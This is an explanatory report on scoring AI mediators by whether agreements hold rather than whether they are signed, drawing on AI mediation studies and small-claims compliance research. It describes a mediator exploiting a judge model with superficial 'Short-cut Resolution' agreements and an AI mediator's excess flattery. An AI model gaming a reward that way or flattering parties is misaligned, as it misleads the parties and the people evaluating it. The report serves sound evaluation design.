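# Scoring AI mediators on whether agreements hold, not on whether they are signed

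## What AI mediators do and what they are scored on today

In mediation, a neutral third person helps the parties to a dispute work out their own agreement but has no power to impose one. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates about their work. Mediators gather background before anyone meets, set an agenda, hear grievances, and carry messages between rooms when people will not sit together. They also speak to each side in private, partly to ask awkward questions. One interviewee's example was whether a party could pay the sum under discussion. Mediators often write up the agreement at the end.

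An AI mediator is an AI system that does some or all of a mediator's work. In practice, it is built on a large language model. The parties might be a buyer and a seller, a divorcing couple, two companies that develop AI, or two rival states.

Like a mediator, an arbitrator is neutral, but an arbitrator hears both sides and issues a binding decision. Parties in mediation can walk out, and the mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed stressed that an outcome does not bind anyone until the parties have formally reviewed and signed it or a court has approved it. A party's own adviser works for one side. Some state negotiators already describe using language models as advisers. According to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*, Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, said in November 2026 that one can ask a model to draft a diplomatic agreement and then ask how the text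 could better reflect Russia's stance. The Romanian outlet Gândul pointed out in *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* that he did not say whether he had done so in the talks with the United States over Ukraine. A tool that is good at advising one party in this way would make a poor mediator.

### How a score shapes a mediator

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the developer has the model conduct many practice mediations and gives each one a score, called the reward. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of message that led to high rewards more likely. In *ProMediConv* (2026), for example, a second language model reads the conversation so far and answers a multiple-choice question about the state of the mediation,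 and a fixed rule turns that answer into the reward.

A developer can also write several sets of instructions for the same model, without changing its parameters, then test them all and keep the set that scores best. This usually has a weaker effect than training because it only chooses among a few candidates, but either way people end up using a mediator that did well on the chosen measure.

The simplest measure is the signature rate, the share of mediated cases that end in a signed agreement. It takes almost no effort to collect and is available the same day.

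Signatures are a proxy, meaning a measure that stands in for the result that matters, which here is whether the agreement holds. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes the target. For example, a school whose funding depends on exam results can drill its pupils on past papers, which raises their results without improving their learning. Similarly, a mediator rewarded for signatures could steer the parties around the one clause they really disagree about and receive the same reward as for a settlement that dealt with it.

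A signature also doesn't show whether signing was a good idea. That depends on what each party would have had without the agreement. Negotiators call a party's best option without a deal its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Suppose a claimant wants $10,000, has a 20% chance of winning it in court, and would spend $500 on the case. Going to court is worth about $1,500 to her on average. She would be better off settling for $3,000 but worse off settling for $1,000, and either settlement would add one signature to the mediator's record.

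Many of the human mediators who spoke to Garcia Ayala and colleagues judged their work by whether the parties could talk to each other afterwards. One described people who come to air their grievances, agree to disagree, and return to the workplace with nothing in writing. Scoring by signature rate would count such a case as a failure, perhaps wrongly.

### What the published tests measure

Most researchers who test AI mediators have measured more than how often parties sign an agreement, but almost all of their other measures come from the conversation itself or from the hour in which it ends.

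In *PROMEDIATE*, a test by Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 plays all the parties in six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, while an AI mediator watches and decides when to speak. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads each turn, infers where each party stands on each topic, and gives every pair of parties an agreement score between 0 and 1. The main measure, consensus change, is the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten.

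When the simulated parties were told to compete hard, consensus rose by 10.65% with a mediator whose instructions drew on theories of mediation, 7.01% with a plainly instructed mediator, and 6.83% with no mediator. When the parties were told to avoid contentious topics, the order reversed, and consensus rose by 17.49% with no mediator, 14.31% with the plainly instructed one, and 13.25% with the theory-based one. When the parties were given no particular conflict style, the three results were nearly equal. Each figure averages only 30 conversations, so the small gaps are weak evidence, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that more mediation produces more agreement.

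The second measure is speed, the time between a drop in consensus of more than 0.1 within ten turns and the mediator's next message. Among the competing parties, the elaborate mediator took 3.71 seconds and the plain one 15.98. The paper defines this delay in turns but reports it in seconds, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing the two mediators. Faster models did not get better results when Liu and colleagues varied the underlying model in a single scenario. The slowest of three models, OpenAI's o4-mini, produced the largest rise in consensus, and the fastest, Claude Sonnet 4, produced the smallest.

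Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade each intervention on how well it addressed the actual obstacle in the talks. The grades had no detectable relation to whether consensus then began to climb faster (a correlation of 0.01), and consensus often fell right after a good intervention. They suggest that some parties were too entrenched to accept even good suggestions, and that some interventions exposed a disagreement the parties had been avoiding, which may help them reach a more lasting agreement later. The second explanation is plausible, but the simulation stops when the talks stop, so it can't test this. If it is right, a mediator trained to raise consensus over the next few turns would learn to avoid exposing such disagreements.

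In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people recruited online played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, always played the buyer. Each pair had either an AI mediator (OpenAI's GPT-5, with a smaller version deciding when to step in), a novice human mediator from the same recruiting platform, or no mediator. The disputes ended in a walk-away in 47.3% of cases with the AI mediator, 58.0% with the human and 54.2% with no mediator. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance in a sample this small (p = .53), so the study found no effect on the walk-away rate, its closest measure to a signature rate.

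It did find one on emotion. The intensity of negative emotion in the seller's messages, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's interventions to 0.18 after them, while the human mediators produced no significant drop. GPT-4.1 labeled the emotions. When Hale and Gratch checked its labels against human raters, they agreed moderately well on anger but hardly agreed on fear and sadness, which also went into the total.

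Hale and Gratch also scored the deal itself. Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the buyer's bad review, the seller's own bad review, and apologies. The buyer's weights were fixed at 57 points for the refund, 16 for getting the seller's review removed, 14 for keeping the buyer's own review up and 13 for an apology. A party's score on each issue is its weight multiplied by how far the party got its way, from 0 to 1, and its total is the sum across the issues. A buyer who gets only a partial refund (counted as one half) and the removal of the seller's review scores 28.5 + 16 = 44.5 points. The joint points are the two parties' totals added together. AI-mediated pairs did better in joint points, relative to human-mediated pairs, when the two sides' priorities differed more and they had more room to trade, though the result fell just short of the usual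 threshold for significance (p = .056). This may be because the AI mediator proposed a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, against 7% for the human mediators.

This comes closer than consensus or emotion to measuring what the parties get out of mediation, but the study scores every walk-away as zero. A seller who walks away pays no refund, which the average seller weighted at 38.9 points, and keeps his own review up, weighted at 15.7. By those weights, walking away is worth about 55 points to him, before subtracting any harm from the dispute continuing. Scoring it as zero means that no agreement can score worse than walking away. The human mediators' pay also favored agreement, because they could earn a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 only if the parties reached a deal.

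*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tests a system for pre-mediation, the earlier stage in which a mediator prepares one party alone before the parties meet. In the first study, 38 students prepared to negotiate chores, quiet hours and guests with two fictional roommates, who never appeared. The AI prepared 20 of the students, and professional human mediators prepared the other 18. After eight to ten minutes of conversation, the students' trust in the mediator and their confidence in a good outcome for everyone had risen by similar amounts in both groups. The AI inferred what the students cared about more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95 for the human mediators.

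The AI was also more flattering, with affirmation in 36.6% of its messages, against 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. After the session, students who had talked to the AI attached slightly more importance to the disputed issues than before (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a human attached less (down 0.36). Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign that the first group's positions had hardened. They rewrote the instructions to make the system push back, and with 22 new students the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. The rise in trust was then smaller and no longer statistically significant. The groups are small and nobody compared the two versions directly. Still, a developer who chose between them based on trust at the end of the session might well have kept the more flattering version.

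| Study | Parties | Main result | Follow-up after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | All models | Consensus change among competing parties: 10.65% with the theory-based mediator, 7.01% with the plain one, 6.83% with none | None; the simulation ends with the talks |
| Hale and Gratch | Human sellers, model buyer | Negative emotion down from 0.24 to 0.18 with the AI mediator; no significant effect on walk-aways | None; the dispute was a role-play |
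| Bergen and Kraus | Human students, fictional roommates | Error in inferring preferences: 0.61 for the AI, 0.95 for human mediators | None; the students never negotiated |

None of the three could have measured compliance, meaning how far the parties do what the agreement requires, because none produced an agreement that anyone had to carry out. Bergen and Kraus list tracking people through actual negotiations as future work. Other work does not measure compliance either. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) uses a model to rate simulated mediations for satisfaction, consensus and the risk of litigation. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025), a survey, says that language models improve the durability of settlements, meaning how long they stay in force and the parties observe them, but gives no measurement to support the claim. As of 5 December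 2026, a search of research preprints had found no AI mediator trained or tested on later compliance. This finding is provisional because the search was short and companies may hold unpublished results.

### The order in which better signals arrive

On the day of signing, an evaluator can only predict whether an agreement will hold, but has more evidence than the signature. The evaluator can read the terms to see how much they require of each side, whether they contain dates and amounts, and whether anyone could tell if a party broke them. The evaluator can also estimate how each party's result compares with its no-deal outcome, and ask the parties whether they think the terms are fair.

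The first evidence of conduct comes over the following weeks and months. Lawyers review the text, a court approves it, or a legislature ratifies it. Some agreements fail at this stage. One mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues of a case that reopened a year later because one spouse had not yet reviewed the document with an attorney and would not sign. Then the first obligations fall due, such as a payment, an inspection, or a report that one AI developer owes another. Early complaints and requests to change the terms also come in this period.

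It takes years to see whether the agreement is still in force and still observed, whether the parties renegotiated it and who benefited, and how each party has fared. Even then, evaluators can only estimate how the parties would have fared without a deal.

Later signals, such as whether an agreement still holds after five years, are closer to what the parties wanted from mediation but much harder to train on. Reinforcement learning needs many scored cases, and a simulation can supply thousands if each can be scored when the talks end. Treaties and large settlements are few, and a change of government or a fall in prices can break a well-mediated agreement within five years. By the time the five-year result is known, the developer will probably have replaced the model that mediated the agreement.

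## What a signature fails to show

There is a good case for scoring an AI mediator on signatures. An evaluator knows the result the same day, and two evaluators looking at the same case will agree on it. A signature also comes right after the mediator's work, so it is fairly easy to credit to the mediator. It is harder to blame the mediator for a breakdown years later, because outside events can also cause one.

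*Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation* (1992) draws on observations of 73 hearings led by human mediators at two community mediation centers in New York State. The researchers measured short-term success by whether the parties reached agreement, how far they achieved their goals, and how satisfied they were right afterwards. Success was more likely when the mediator showed empathy, structured the discussion, and got the parties thinking. It was also more likely when the parties worked on the problem together, and less likely when they were hostile or when intangible issues were prominent. So the mediator deserves some of the credit for a signature, and the parties and their dispute account for much of the rest.

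Another argument is that parties must reach an agreement before they can keep it. A mediator whose few agreements all last for decades is of little use to the many parties who leave without one.

The parties are also entitled to judge their own deal. They usually know things no evaluator does, such as how badly they need money this month or how much they dread a trial. Two armies may want a ceasefire that both expect to last only a few weeks, because it lets them evacuate the wounded. A mediator scored only on how long agreements last would have a reason to talk the armies out of it.

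These are good reasons to give signatures some weight, but they don't make signatures sufficient. The argument from the parties' own judgment depends on the parties understanding what they are signing, and the mediator influences that. In the New York hearings, asking embarrassing questions was one of five mediator behaviors that were either unrelated to short-term success or associated with less of it. A mediator trained on signatures would therefore have little reason to ask whether a party can pay, though that strongly affects whether the agreement holds. It could also learn to talk a party into a deal that is worse than no deal.

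### A mediator trained to finish

*ProMediConv* comes closest to directly testing an AI mediator. The researchers took 972 real cases from 15 Chinese books on mediation and had language models rewrite them as dialogues without changing the facts or the final settlement. About 72% of the cases are neighbor, labor, family, land, or estate disputes. The researchers kept a tenth of all the cases, about 97, for testing. In the practice mediations, language models play the parties, using profiles that describe who each person is, what happened, and what they are claiming.

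In the mediator, a small model picks one of 11 strategies, such as praising a party or asking one side to see the other's point of view, and a larger model writes the message. The researchers first trained the small model to copy the strategies that mediators used in the real cases, then used reinforcement learning over 1,000 practice mediations. A judge model rates whether the situation has worsened, stayed the same, improved, or reached an explicit resolution. The reward is the average of several ratings. A case counts as a success if the judge rates it as resolved within 20 turns.

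The researchers also tracked each party's stance on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, the party denies any responsibility. At the second, it admits some of the facts but not full responsibility. At the third, it begins to bargain over details, and at the top it explicitly accepts the resolution. The stance measure is the average number of levels the parties climb between the start and end of the conversation, so its maximum is 3.

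| Training of the mediator | Success rate | Average change in stance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.689 | 0.803 |
| Copying real mediators | 0.769 | 0.967 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 0.907 | 0.989 |

Copying real mediators improved both measures. Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate by 0.138 but the change in stance by only 0.022, which is small enough to be noise in a test of this size. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which contains no explicit signal about stance. The largest change in stance, 1.086, came from a mediator that had only received instructions. Its success rate of 0.767 was not the highest, so a developer choosing by success rate would not have picked it.

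There are two reasons to be careful with the figure of 0.907. First, the success rate comes from the same kind of judge that supplied the reward in training, so it partly measures how well the mediator learned to satisfy that judge. Second, the researchers asked eight experienced human mediators which conversations had really reached completion, but those conversations came from a different model that was not trained on this reward. Change in stance correlated at 0.74 with the human ratings and at 0.68 with the automated success rate. The measures therefore mostly rise and fall together in ordinary use, but they diverged when the developers trained a model to raise one of them.

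The researchers also describe what they call Short-cut Resolution, in which a mediator gets a superficial agreement without addressing all the parties' claims. They attribute it to mediators exploiting the reward model by ending the conversation in a way that the judge will accept as a resolution. In their example, Mrs. Qiu was walking her dog when two cats attacked it and then bit and scratched her, and she wants the cats' owner, Mr. Li, to pay her medical costs.

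In one version, the trained mediator took 14 turns. Mrs. Qiu said she could accept Mr. Li paying part of the costs, Mr. Li agreed, and both had climbed all three levels. In the other, a different mediator took 12 turns. Mr. Li was still offering only partial responsibility because Mrs. Qiu had kicked at the cat, and Mrs. Qiu was willing to compromise but wanted her costs covered fairly. The mediator then announced that Mr. Li bore the main responsibility and that both had agreed to work things out, though they hadn't settled who would pay what and had climbed an average of 1.5 levels. The judge counted both conversations as complete and gave each a final reward of 1.0.

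The mediator that took the short cut was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model working from instructions. Nobody had trained it on this reward, so it can't have learned to exploit it. But the example shows that the judge will pass an unfinished agreement. A mediator trained on the judge's verdicts could find this loophole, and if it sometimes did, we would expect lopsided gains like those in the table. Counting short cuts before and after reinforcement learning would give much better evidence.

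Even the better of the two agreements would be hard to follow up. It requires Mr. Li to pay part of the medical costs but sets no amount or date, so he could send Mrs. Qiu a very small sum and claim to have complied.

### Following human agreements after the signing

Simulated parties never have to carry out their agreements, so the evidence on what happens after signing comes from human mediators. For *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, Pruitt and colleagues (1993) recorded 73 community mediation sessions and interviewed the participants right after the session and again four to eight months later. The researchers defined the quality of an agreement as how far it solved the parties' immediate problems. They found no relation between quality and long-term success, which covered whether the parties complied, how they got on, and whether new problems had come up.

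Clear and feasible terms did not predict long-term success either, which makes it hard to judge durability from the text at signing. The process was a better predictor, and agreements did better when the parties had worked on the problem together and felt that the procedure was fair. A plausible reason is that neighbors who have learned to solve one problem together can solve the next one, including problems with the agreement itself.

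However, the study is small. With 73 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant, and no more than 73 cases can have both ended in agreement and had follow-up answers months later. A modest link between good terms and compliance could easily have gone undetected. The sessions also lasted only about 75 minutes, and a treaty with hundreds of clauses may depend much more on clear drafting than a promise to keep the music down does.

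Mediation can also have good long-term results. *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001) reports on families 12 years after they were randomly assigned to mediate or litigate a custody dispute. Among parents who lived apart from their children, those who had mediated kept in more contact with the children, were more involved in their lives, and had more influence on how the other parent raised them. The extra involvement did not bring more conflict between the parents. Random assignment rules out the explanation that easier families chose mediation. But the study compares mediation with litigation, so an evaluator can't use it to predict which mediated agreements will last.

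Follow-up of this kind is rare. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* is a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies. Each result compares mediation with an alternative, such as a judge's decision, and a positive number means mediation did better.

| Outcome | Number of results | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement rate | 20 | +0.11 |
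| Satisfaction with the outcome | 15 | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 11 | +0.13 |
| Perceived fairness | 10 | +0.14 |
| Perceived compliance | 5 | +0.16 |
| Long-term satisfaction | 1 | +0.15 |

The review has five results on compliance, four times as many on settlement, and only one on long-term satisfaction. The compliance results record whether people thought they or the other side had complied, which is weaker evidence than payment records, and only one of the five came from a study with random assignment. Still, the average effect on compliance is positive, so this limited evidence does not suggest that mediated settlements are especially likely to be broken. The main lesson for AI mediators is that a developer who wanted to train a model on human records would find many cases labeled "settled" and very few labeled "kept".

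### Incentives that fade

Political scientists have studied whether agreements hold more closely, because a broken peace agreement is easy to notice. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, used international crises from 1918 to 2001 to test whether mediation helps in the short run but can do harm in the long run. Mediation makes it easier for the parties to find terms that both can accept. But a mediator, often a powerful state, may also add its own incentives, such as aid for a party that signs or penalties for one that refuses. As the mediator's influence wanes and the parties' demands change over the years, the parties are left with terms that made sense only while the incentives lasted. The agreement may then be less durable than one they would have reached alone.

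A simple bargaining model helps to explain how this works. Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, a review of research on ending wars, describes two sides, A and B, that can either divide something of value R or fight over it. Fighting costs them cA and cB. Side A puts its own chance of winning at pA, while B puts A's chance at pB. A division that both sides prefer to fighting exists only if

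pA − pB ≤ (cA + cB) / R

In other words, the sides can disagree about who would win, but not by more than the cost of fighting relative to the prize.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, fighting would cost each side 10, A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and B thinks A's chance is only 40%. A expects to get 60 from fighting (70 minus the cost of 10) and B expects to get 50, so no division of 100 will satisfy both. A mediator then offers each side 10 for keeping the peace. A now needs only 50 from the division and B only 40, and they sign a deal that gives A 55 and B 45. When the payments stop, both sides again expect more from war than from the agreement. Unless their beliefs or the costs of war have changed, both have a reason to break it.

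If the mediator had instead persuaded A, with good evidence, that A's real chance of winning was 55%, A would have expected 45 from fighting. A and B would then have had terms that they both preferred to war without any payments, and they would still have preferred those terms after the mediator left. A score that counts signatures would give the mediator the same credit for either agreement.

Several studies of real conflicts have found a similar difference. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared facilitation, in which the mediator mainly helps the parties communicate, with formulation, in which it proposes terms, and manipulation, in which it uses rewards and threats. Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement, while facilitation did the most to produce lasting reductions in tension. Manipulation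 also contributed most to calming the crisis itself, so it did more than produce signatures.

A 2015 study by L. Reid, summarized in Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements*, examined mediation attempts in civil wars between 1989 and 2006. Reid separated capability leverage, the material strength to reward and punish, from credibility leverage, which comes from knowing the conflict well and being visibly committed to the peace process. Mediators with capability leverage were more likely to get an agreement signed. Agreements reached with credibility leverage lasted more than twice as long as those reached without it, although they could take longer to reach. A funder who ranked these mediators by signature rate would therefore have favored those with capability leverage over those who produced longer-lasting agreements.

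Ruhe and Volg (2021) challenge this account in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, a reanalysis of the published evidence on international crises. They found that crises with manipulative mediation were followed by considerably more stability than crises with no mediation, though the advantage weakened and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Mediation without manipulation was not correlated with stability. *Mediating International Crises*, which draws on the same historical database as the 2006 study, also found that mediated crises tended toward a long-term reduction in tension.

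In *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley (2021) accepted that lighter forms of mediation do less for stability than he had originally found, but maintained that almost all of his original conclusions still had support. Part of the disagreement is about which measure to use. Survival is the share of agreements still holding at a given time, while the hazard rate is the risk that an agreement that has held so far will break in the next period. Suppose 5 of 100 mediated agreements break in the first year, and a tenth of the remainder break in each later year. Of 100 unmediated agreements, 30 break in the first year and a twentieth of the remainder in each later year. After three years, about 77 mediated agreements and 63 unmediated ones still hold, so mediation looks better on survival but worse on the hazard rate, which has been twice as high for mediated agreements since the first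 year.

Both sides still agree that the benefit of heavy-handed mediation is greatest early on and then fades. An evaluator who checked after one year would therefore get a more favorable result than one who checked after seven.

According to The National's review of *The Mediation Dilemma*, Beardsley concedes that mediation "can be strictly better" than letting the fighting escalate, even when the long-term prospects for peace are grim. He also counts the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel as a long-term success, despite the pressure that President Carter put on the Israeli prime minister. The leverage worked because the United States kept it up. It had its own interest in keeping the peace, so it could credibly promise to maintain the pressure, and it gave both countries generous aid. Israel also had a strong reason to make the deal last, because it could not recover the Sinai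 without another war. The book's most important recommendation is that the mediator keep overseeing the agreement after the parties sign.

### What carries over to AI mediators

The studies of human mediators follow real agreements, but a developer can learn only so much from them, because none of these mediators went through a thousand practice cases with a reward at the end of each. Suppose the human mediators who get the most signatures also get the most lasting agreements, because both come from patience and skill. A model trained on signatures could still learn to close early, if that is easier to learn than patience. *ProMediConv* does involve this kind of training, but it has no real agreements to follow.

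The findings on leverage are also hard to apply to AI mediators, which have no aid budget unless the state or company that runs them provides one. They can still influence the parties in ways that might fade once the conversation ends, such as through flattery, a sense of urgency, or an argument that looks weaker the next morning. A party who signs under that influence may feel differently when the first payment is due. This is only an analogy with Beardsley's mechanism, and testing it would require follow-up, which the published studies of AI mediators lack.

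Rohner reports theoretical work by Fey and Ramsay in which a mediator can change the outcome of a crisis only if it has its own source of information about the parties. An AI mediator that knows only what the two sides type into it would not have one. But in other models Rohner reviews, a mediator can make agreement easier by keeping what each side tells it confidential.

Mediators also don't receive a random selection of disputes. According to research that Rohner reviews, parties to civil wars tend to accept mediation only when the fighting is at its most intense. If so, mediated agreements may break more often because the conflicts behind them were worse. But governments that want the prestige of a successful mediation prefer conflicts where an agreement looks achievable. These tendencies bias comparisons with unmediated agreements in opposite directions, and Rohner concludes that researchers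 have found it difficult to establish that mediation has any causal effect.

AI mediators could be given cases of unequal difficulty. A court might send one its most routine claims, while a foreign ministry might use one only after human envoys had failed. The ministry's agreements would probably break more often regardless of the mediator's quality, so an evaluator would have to adjust for the difference in cases before comparing the two mediators.

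Random assignment avoids this problem where it is possible, as it was for the custody disputes. A small-claims court could randomly assign cases to two versions of an AI mediator, one trained to get signatures and the other to do well on a broader score, and check eight months later who had paid. The results might not apply to treaties, but they would show whether training for signatures reduces compliance, at least in small claims.

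## Scoring compliance without rewarding easy promises

To score compliance, an evaluator has to decide what counts as an obligation and what counts as keeping it. These questions are much easier to settle fairly before anyone has broken a promise.

### From an agreement to a score

The evaluator first lists each obligation separately, with the party that owes it. A single sentence often contains several. If two companies agree to share safety reports and to answer questions about them within ten days, each company has two obligations, making four in total.

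Each obligation then needs a date and a test that an outsider could apply. Suppose an AI mediator helps two AI developers reach an agreement, and one of them takes on these obligations:

| Obligation | Test | Due | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a contact person | The other developer has a name and a working phone number | 7 days after signing | The other developer |
| Publish a joint statement | The agreed text is on the company's website | 14 days after signing | The evaluator |
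| Attend a yearly meeting | A company director is on the attendance list | 30 June each year | The chair of the meeting |
| Let outside testers examine new models | The testers had working access for at least 30 days | Before each release | The testers |

The last obligation falls due only when the developer releases a model. In a year without a release, the evaluator should leave this obligation out of the calculation, because counting it as kept would credit the developer for a promise it never had to act on.

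Whoever checks compliance should be able to see what happened and have little to gain from the answer. This rules out the mediator and the company that built it. When the facts are simple, the other party can often do the checking. For *Mediation in Small Claims Court* (McEwen and Maiman, 1984), researchers asked plaintiffs in Maine whether the defendants had paid. When the researchers could compare a plaintiff's answer with the defendant's, the two matched in 91% of cases, and most mismatches arose because the interviews took place at different times. Two rival developers would probably agree less often about whether testers had "working access", so a third party should check that.

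Parties often keep an obligation partly or late, so the evaluator should decide in advance how much credit to give. For money, a sensible measure is the share of the amount due so far that has been paid. If a defendant owes $1,200 in twelve monthly payments and has paid $500 after six months, he has paid 83% of what was due, though only 42% of the total. McEwen and Maiman measured payment against the total and acknowledged that this misclassified some people who were paying in installments. By the last interview, defendants had fully paid only 31% of the mediated and negotiated settlements that set up installments and had partly paid another 53%, though some of those partial payers may not have missed a payment.

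How much a delay matters depends on the obligation. A payment that arrives a month late is still worth nearly the full amount, while access for testers is worth much less once the model is on sale. The evaluator could give half credit for a late payment and none for late access, as long as the rule is in place before the parties sign.

When a party fails to perform, the evaluator should also record whether it could have performed. Someone who has lost his job and someone who has decided not to pay both get zero for the missed payment, but more time might help only the first. The evaluator can look at whether the party gave warning before the deadline, did what it could, and had the money or staff to perform. The evaluator should also note whether the other side stopped performing first.

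A defendant's inability to pay shouldn't automatically excuse the mediator, who could have asked whether the defendant could afford the payments. The evaluator can report compliance twice, once counting every failure and once excluding failures caused by events nobody could reasonably have foreseen, such as a factory fire. If the parties have agreed to change a term, the evaluator tests the new version from the date of the change.

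For agreements that run for years, the Kroc Institute's Peace Accords Matrix database is a useful model because it scores the implementation of peace agreements annually. An agreement with compliance of 20%, 50% and 80% in its first three years has the same average as one that goes from 80% to 50% to 20%, even though the parties are slowly carrying out the first agreement and compliance with the second is declining.

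### Who paid in small claims court

Small claims courts provide some of the best evidence on compliance with mediated agreements, because most of the obligations are sums of money. McEwen and Maiman (1981), in *Small Claims Mediation in Maine*, compared three courts that offered mediation with three that did not, and interviewed the parties four to eight weeks after their cases. Defendants had paid 70.6% of mediated settlements in full, compared with 33.8% of judgments in cases that a judge decided. When mediation failed and the case went to a judge, the figure was 52.8%.

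In their 1984 article, McEwen and Maiman analyzed 316 of these cases in more detail. They contacted the parties again 6 to 18 months after the court date if the defendant had not yet paid in full.

| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full at first interview | Paid in full at follow-up | Nothing paid at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated settlement | 114 | 72.8% | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Settlement negotiated without a mediator | 29 | 37.9% | 48.3% | 13.8% |
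| Judgment after failed mediation | 36 | 55.6% | 61.1% | 25.0% |
| Judgment without mediation | 137 | 35.0% | 44.5% | 35.0% |

McEwen and Maiman attribute much of the difference to consent. People who could have refused a settlement feel more responsible for it, and a concession from the plaintiff puts pressure on the defendant to do his part. In all 14 cases where the plaintiff also took on an obligation, such as repairing a faulty swimming pool, the defendant complied fully.

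But some of the difference comes from defendants who paid on the spot. About 35% of mediated and negotiated settlements provided for immediate payment, against 9% of judgments, and defendants almost always made these payments. Among the remaining cases, defendants paid 61% of settlements and 44% of judgments in full, a gap of 17 percentage points, compared with 26 for all cases. Immediate payment is good for the plaintiff, and the mediator deserves credit for arranging it, but it is poor evidence that people will later keep promises they make in mediation.

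### The dispute over admitted liability

Neil Vidmar, who had studied a small claims court in Ontario, offered another explanation. Some defendants admit before the hearing that they owe part of the claim, which Vidmar called admitted liability. If a plaintiff asks for $750 and the defendant concedes $500, only $250 is in dispute. In Ontario, mediation settled 74% of the cases in which the defendant admitted part of the debt and 51% of those in which he denied all of it. A person who already accepts that he owes money may be more willing to pay it. If so, mediated settlements could have a better payment record simply because mediators settle more of the cases in which the defendant would have paid anyway.

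McEwen and Maiman (1986) tested this by splitting Vidmar's data in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome*. The percentages are for defendants who paid at least part of what they owed.

| Defendant's position before the hearing | Mediated | Adjudicated |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted part of the debt | 93% of 30 cases | 84% of 17 cases |
| Denied the whole debt | 100% of 8 cases | 48% of 29 cases |
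| All cases | 95% of 38 cases | 61% of 46 cases |

Mediation still had the better record in both groups, and McEwen and Maiman concluded that it had an effect of its own. But Vidmar's explanation also accounts for some of the gap. Suppose the adjudicated cases had included the same mix of defendants as the mediated ones, with 30 who admitted part of the debt for every 8 who denied it. At the payment rates in the table, the adjudicated figure would have been

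(30 × 84% + 8 × 48%) / 38 ≈ 76%

This accounts for 15 of the 34 percentage points between 61% and 95% and leaves 19 unexplained. Both numbers are rough because there are so few cases.

In his reply, *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*, Vidmar (1987) argued that neither side had the data to settle the question of compliance. His sample was too small, and McEwen and Maiman had not recorded admitted liability in Maine. He also doubted that consent was why defendants paid. His team had watched 204 mediation hearings, in which mediators hinted to defendants, sometimes quite openly, that they needed to pay and might face sanctions if they didn't. In 73 trials, the team never saw a judge discuss payment. Perhaps judges could have got more defendants to pay by bringing it up.

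An AI mediator could easily remind people of the consequences of not paying, so an evaluator should record whether it does. It also helps to separate voluntary payments from those that follow further legal action by the plaintiff. McEwen and Maiman report that payments after mediation were much more likely to be voluntary, and that admitted liability did not affect this in Vidmar's data. This is probably their best evidence that mediation itself matters, although hints about sanctions could also produce payments that look voluntary.

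Wissler (1995), in *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, studied four courts in the Boston area and found much smaller differences, which could be due to chance. Defendants had paid in full in 62% of mediated settlements, 60% of cases that went straight to trial, and 71% of cases that went to trial after failed mediation. Admitted liability was not related to compliance either, so the study counts against both Vidmar's explanation and McEwen and Maiman's.

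At least 60% of the people who had been through mediation took part in Wissler's interviews, but only 36% of those with adjudicated cases did at two of the courts and 16% at the other two. If plaintiffs who had received their money were more willing to talk, the compliance figure for adjudicated cases would be too high. Wissler doubts this, because the failed-mediation group also paid well and had a normal response rate. She interviewed people 6 to 12 weeks after the court date, so her results can't show what happened to longer payment plans.

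In both the Maine and Massachusetts studies, defendants were more likely to pay in full when they owed less money and when the amount was a smaller share of the original claim. Mediated settlements in Maine averaged 55% of the claim, compared with 80% for adjudicated awards. A mediator can therefore improve its compliance score by persuading plaintiffs to accept less.

In *The Efficacy of Mandatory Mediation in Courts of Limited Jurisdiction*, Flynn and Kirgis reviewed 358 cases that a court in Missoula County, Montana, sent to mediation between 2019 and 2023. About three quarters were eviction cases. Many agreements failed and went back to the judge, and fewer than half of all the cases ended in a settlement that needed no further court action. Agreements reached by video were significantly less likely to last than those reached in person, which is a reason to test whether agreements reached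 through on-screen AI mediators also fail more often. But video mediation spread during the pandemic, when a national eviction moratorium was also in force, so the video and in-person cases may have differed in other ways.

Flynn and Kirgis counted a case as settled if the court's records showed nothing after mediation, or only a request from the plaintiff to dismiss it. An evaluator could easily apply the same test to thousands of cases. But a landlord who never received the agreed payment may have decided that going back to court wasn't worth the trouble. An older study that Flynn and Kirgis review found that when one side broke a mediated agreement, the other side most often did nothing. Phoning a sample of the parties would show how often agreements were broken without the court's records showing it.

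### Adjusting for the mix of cases

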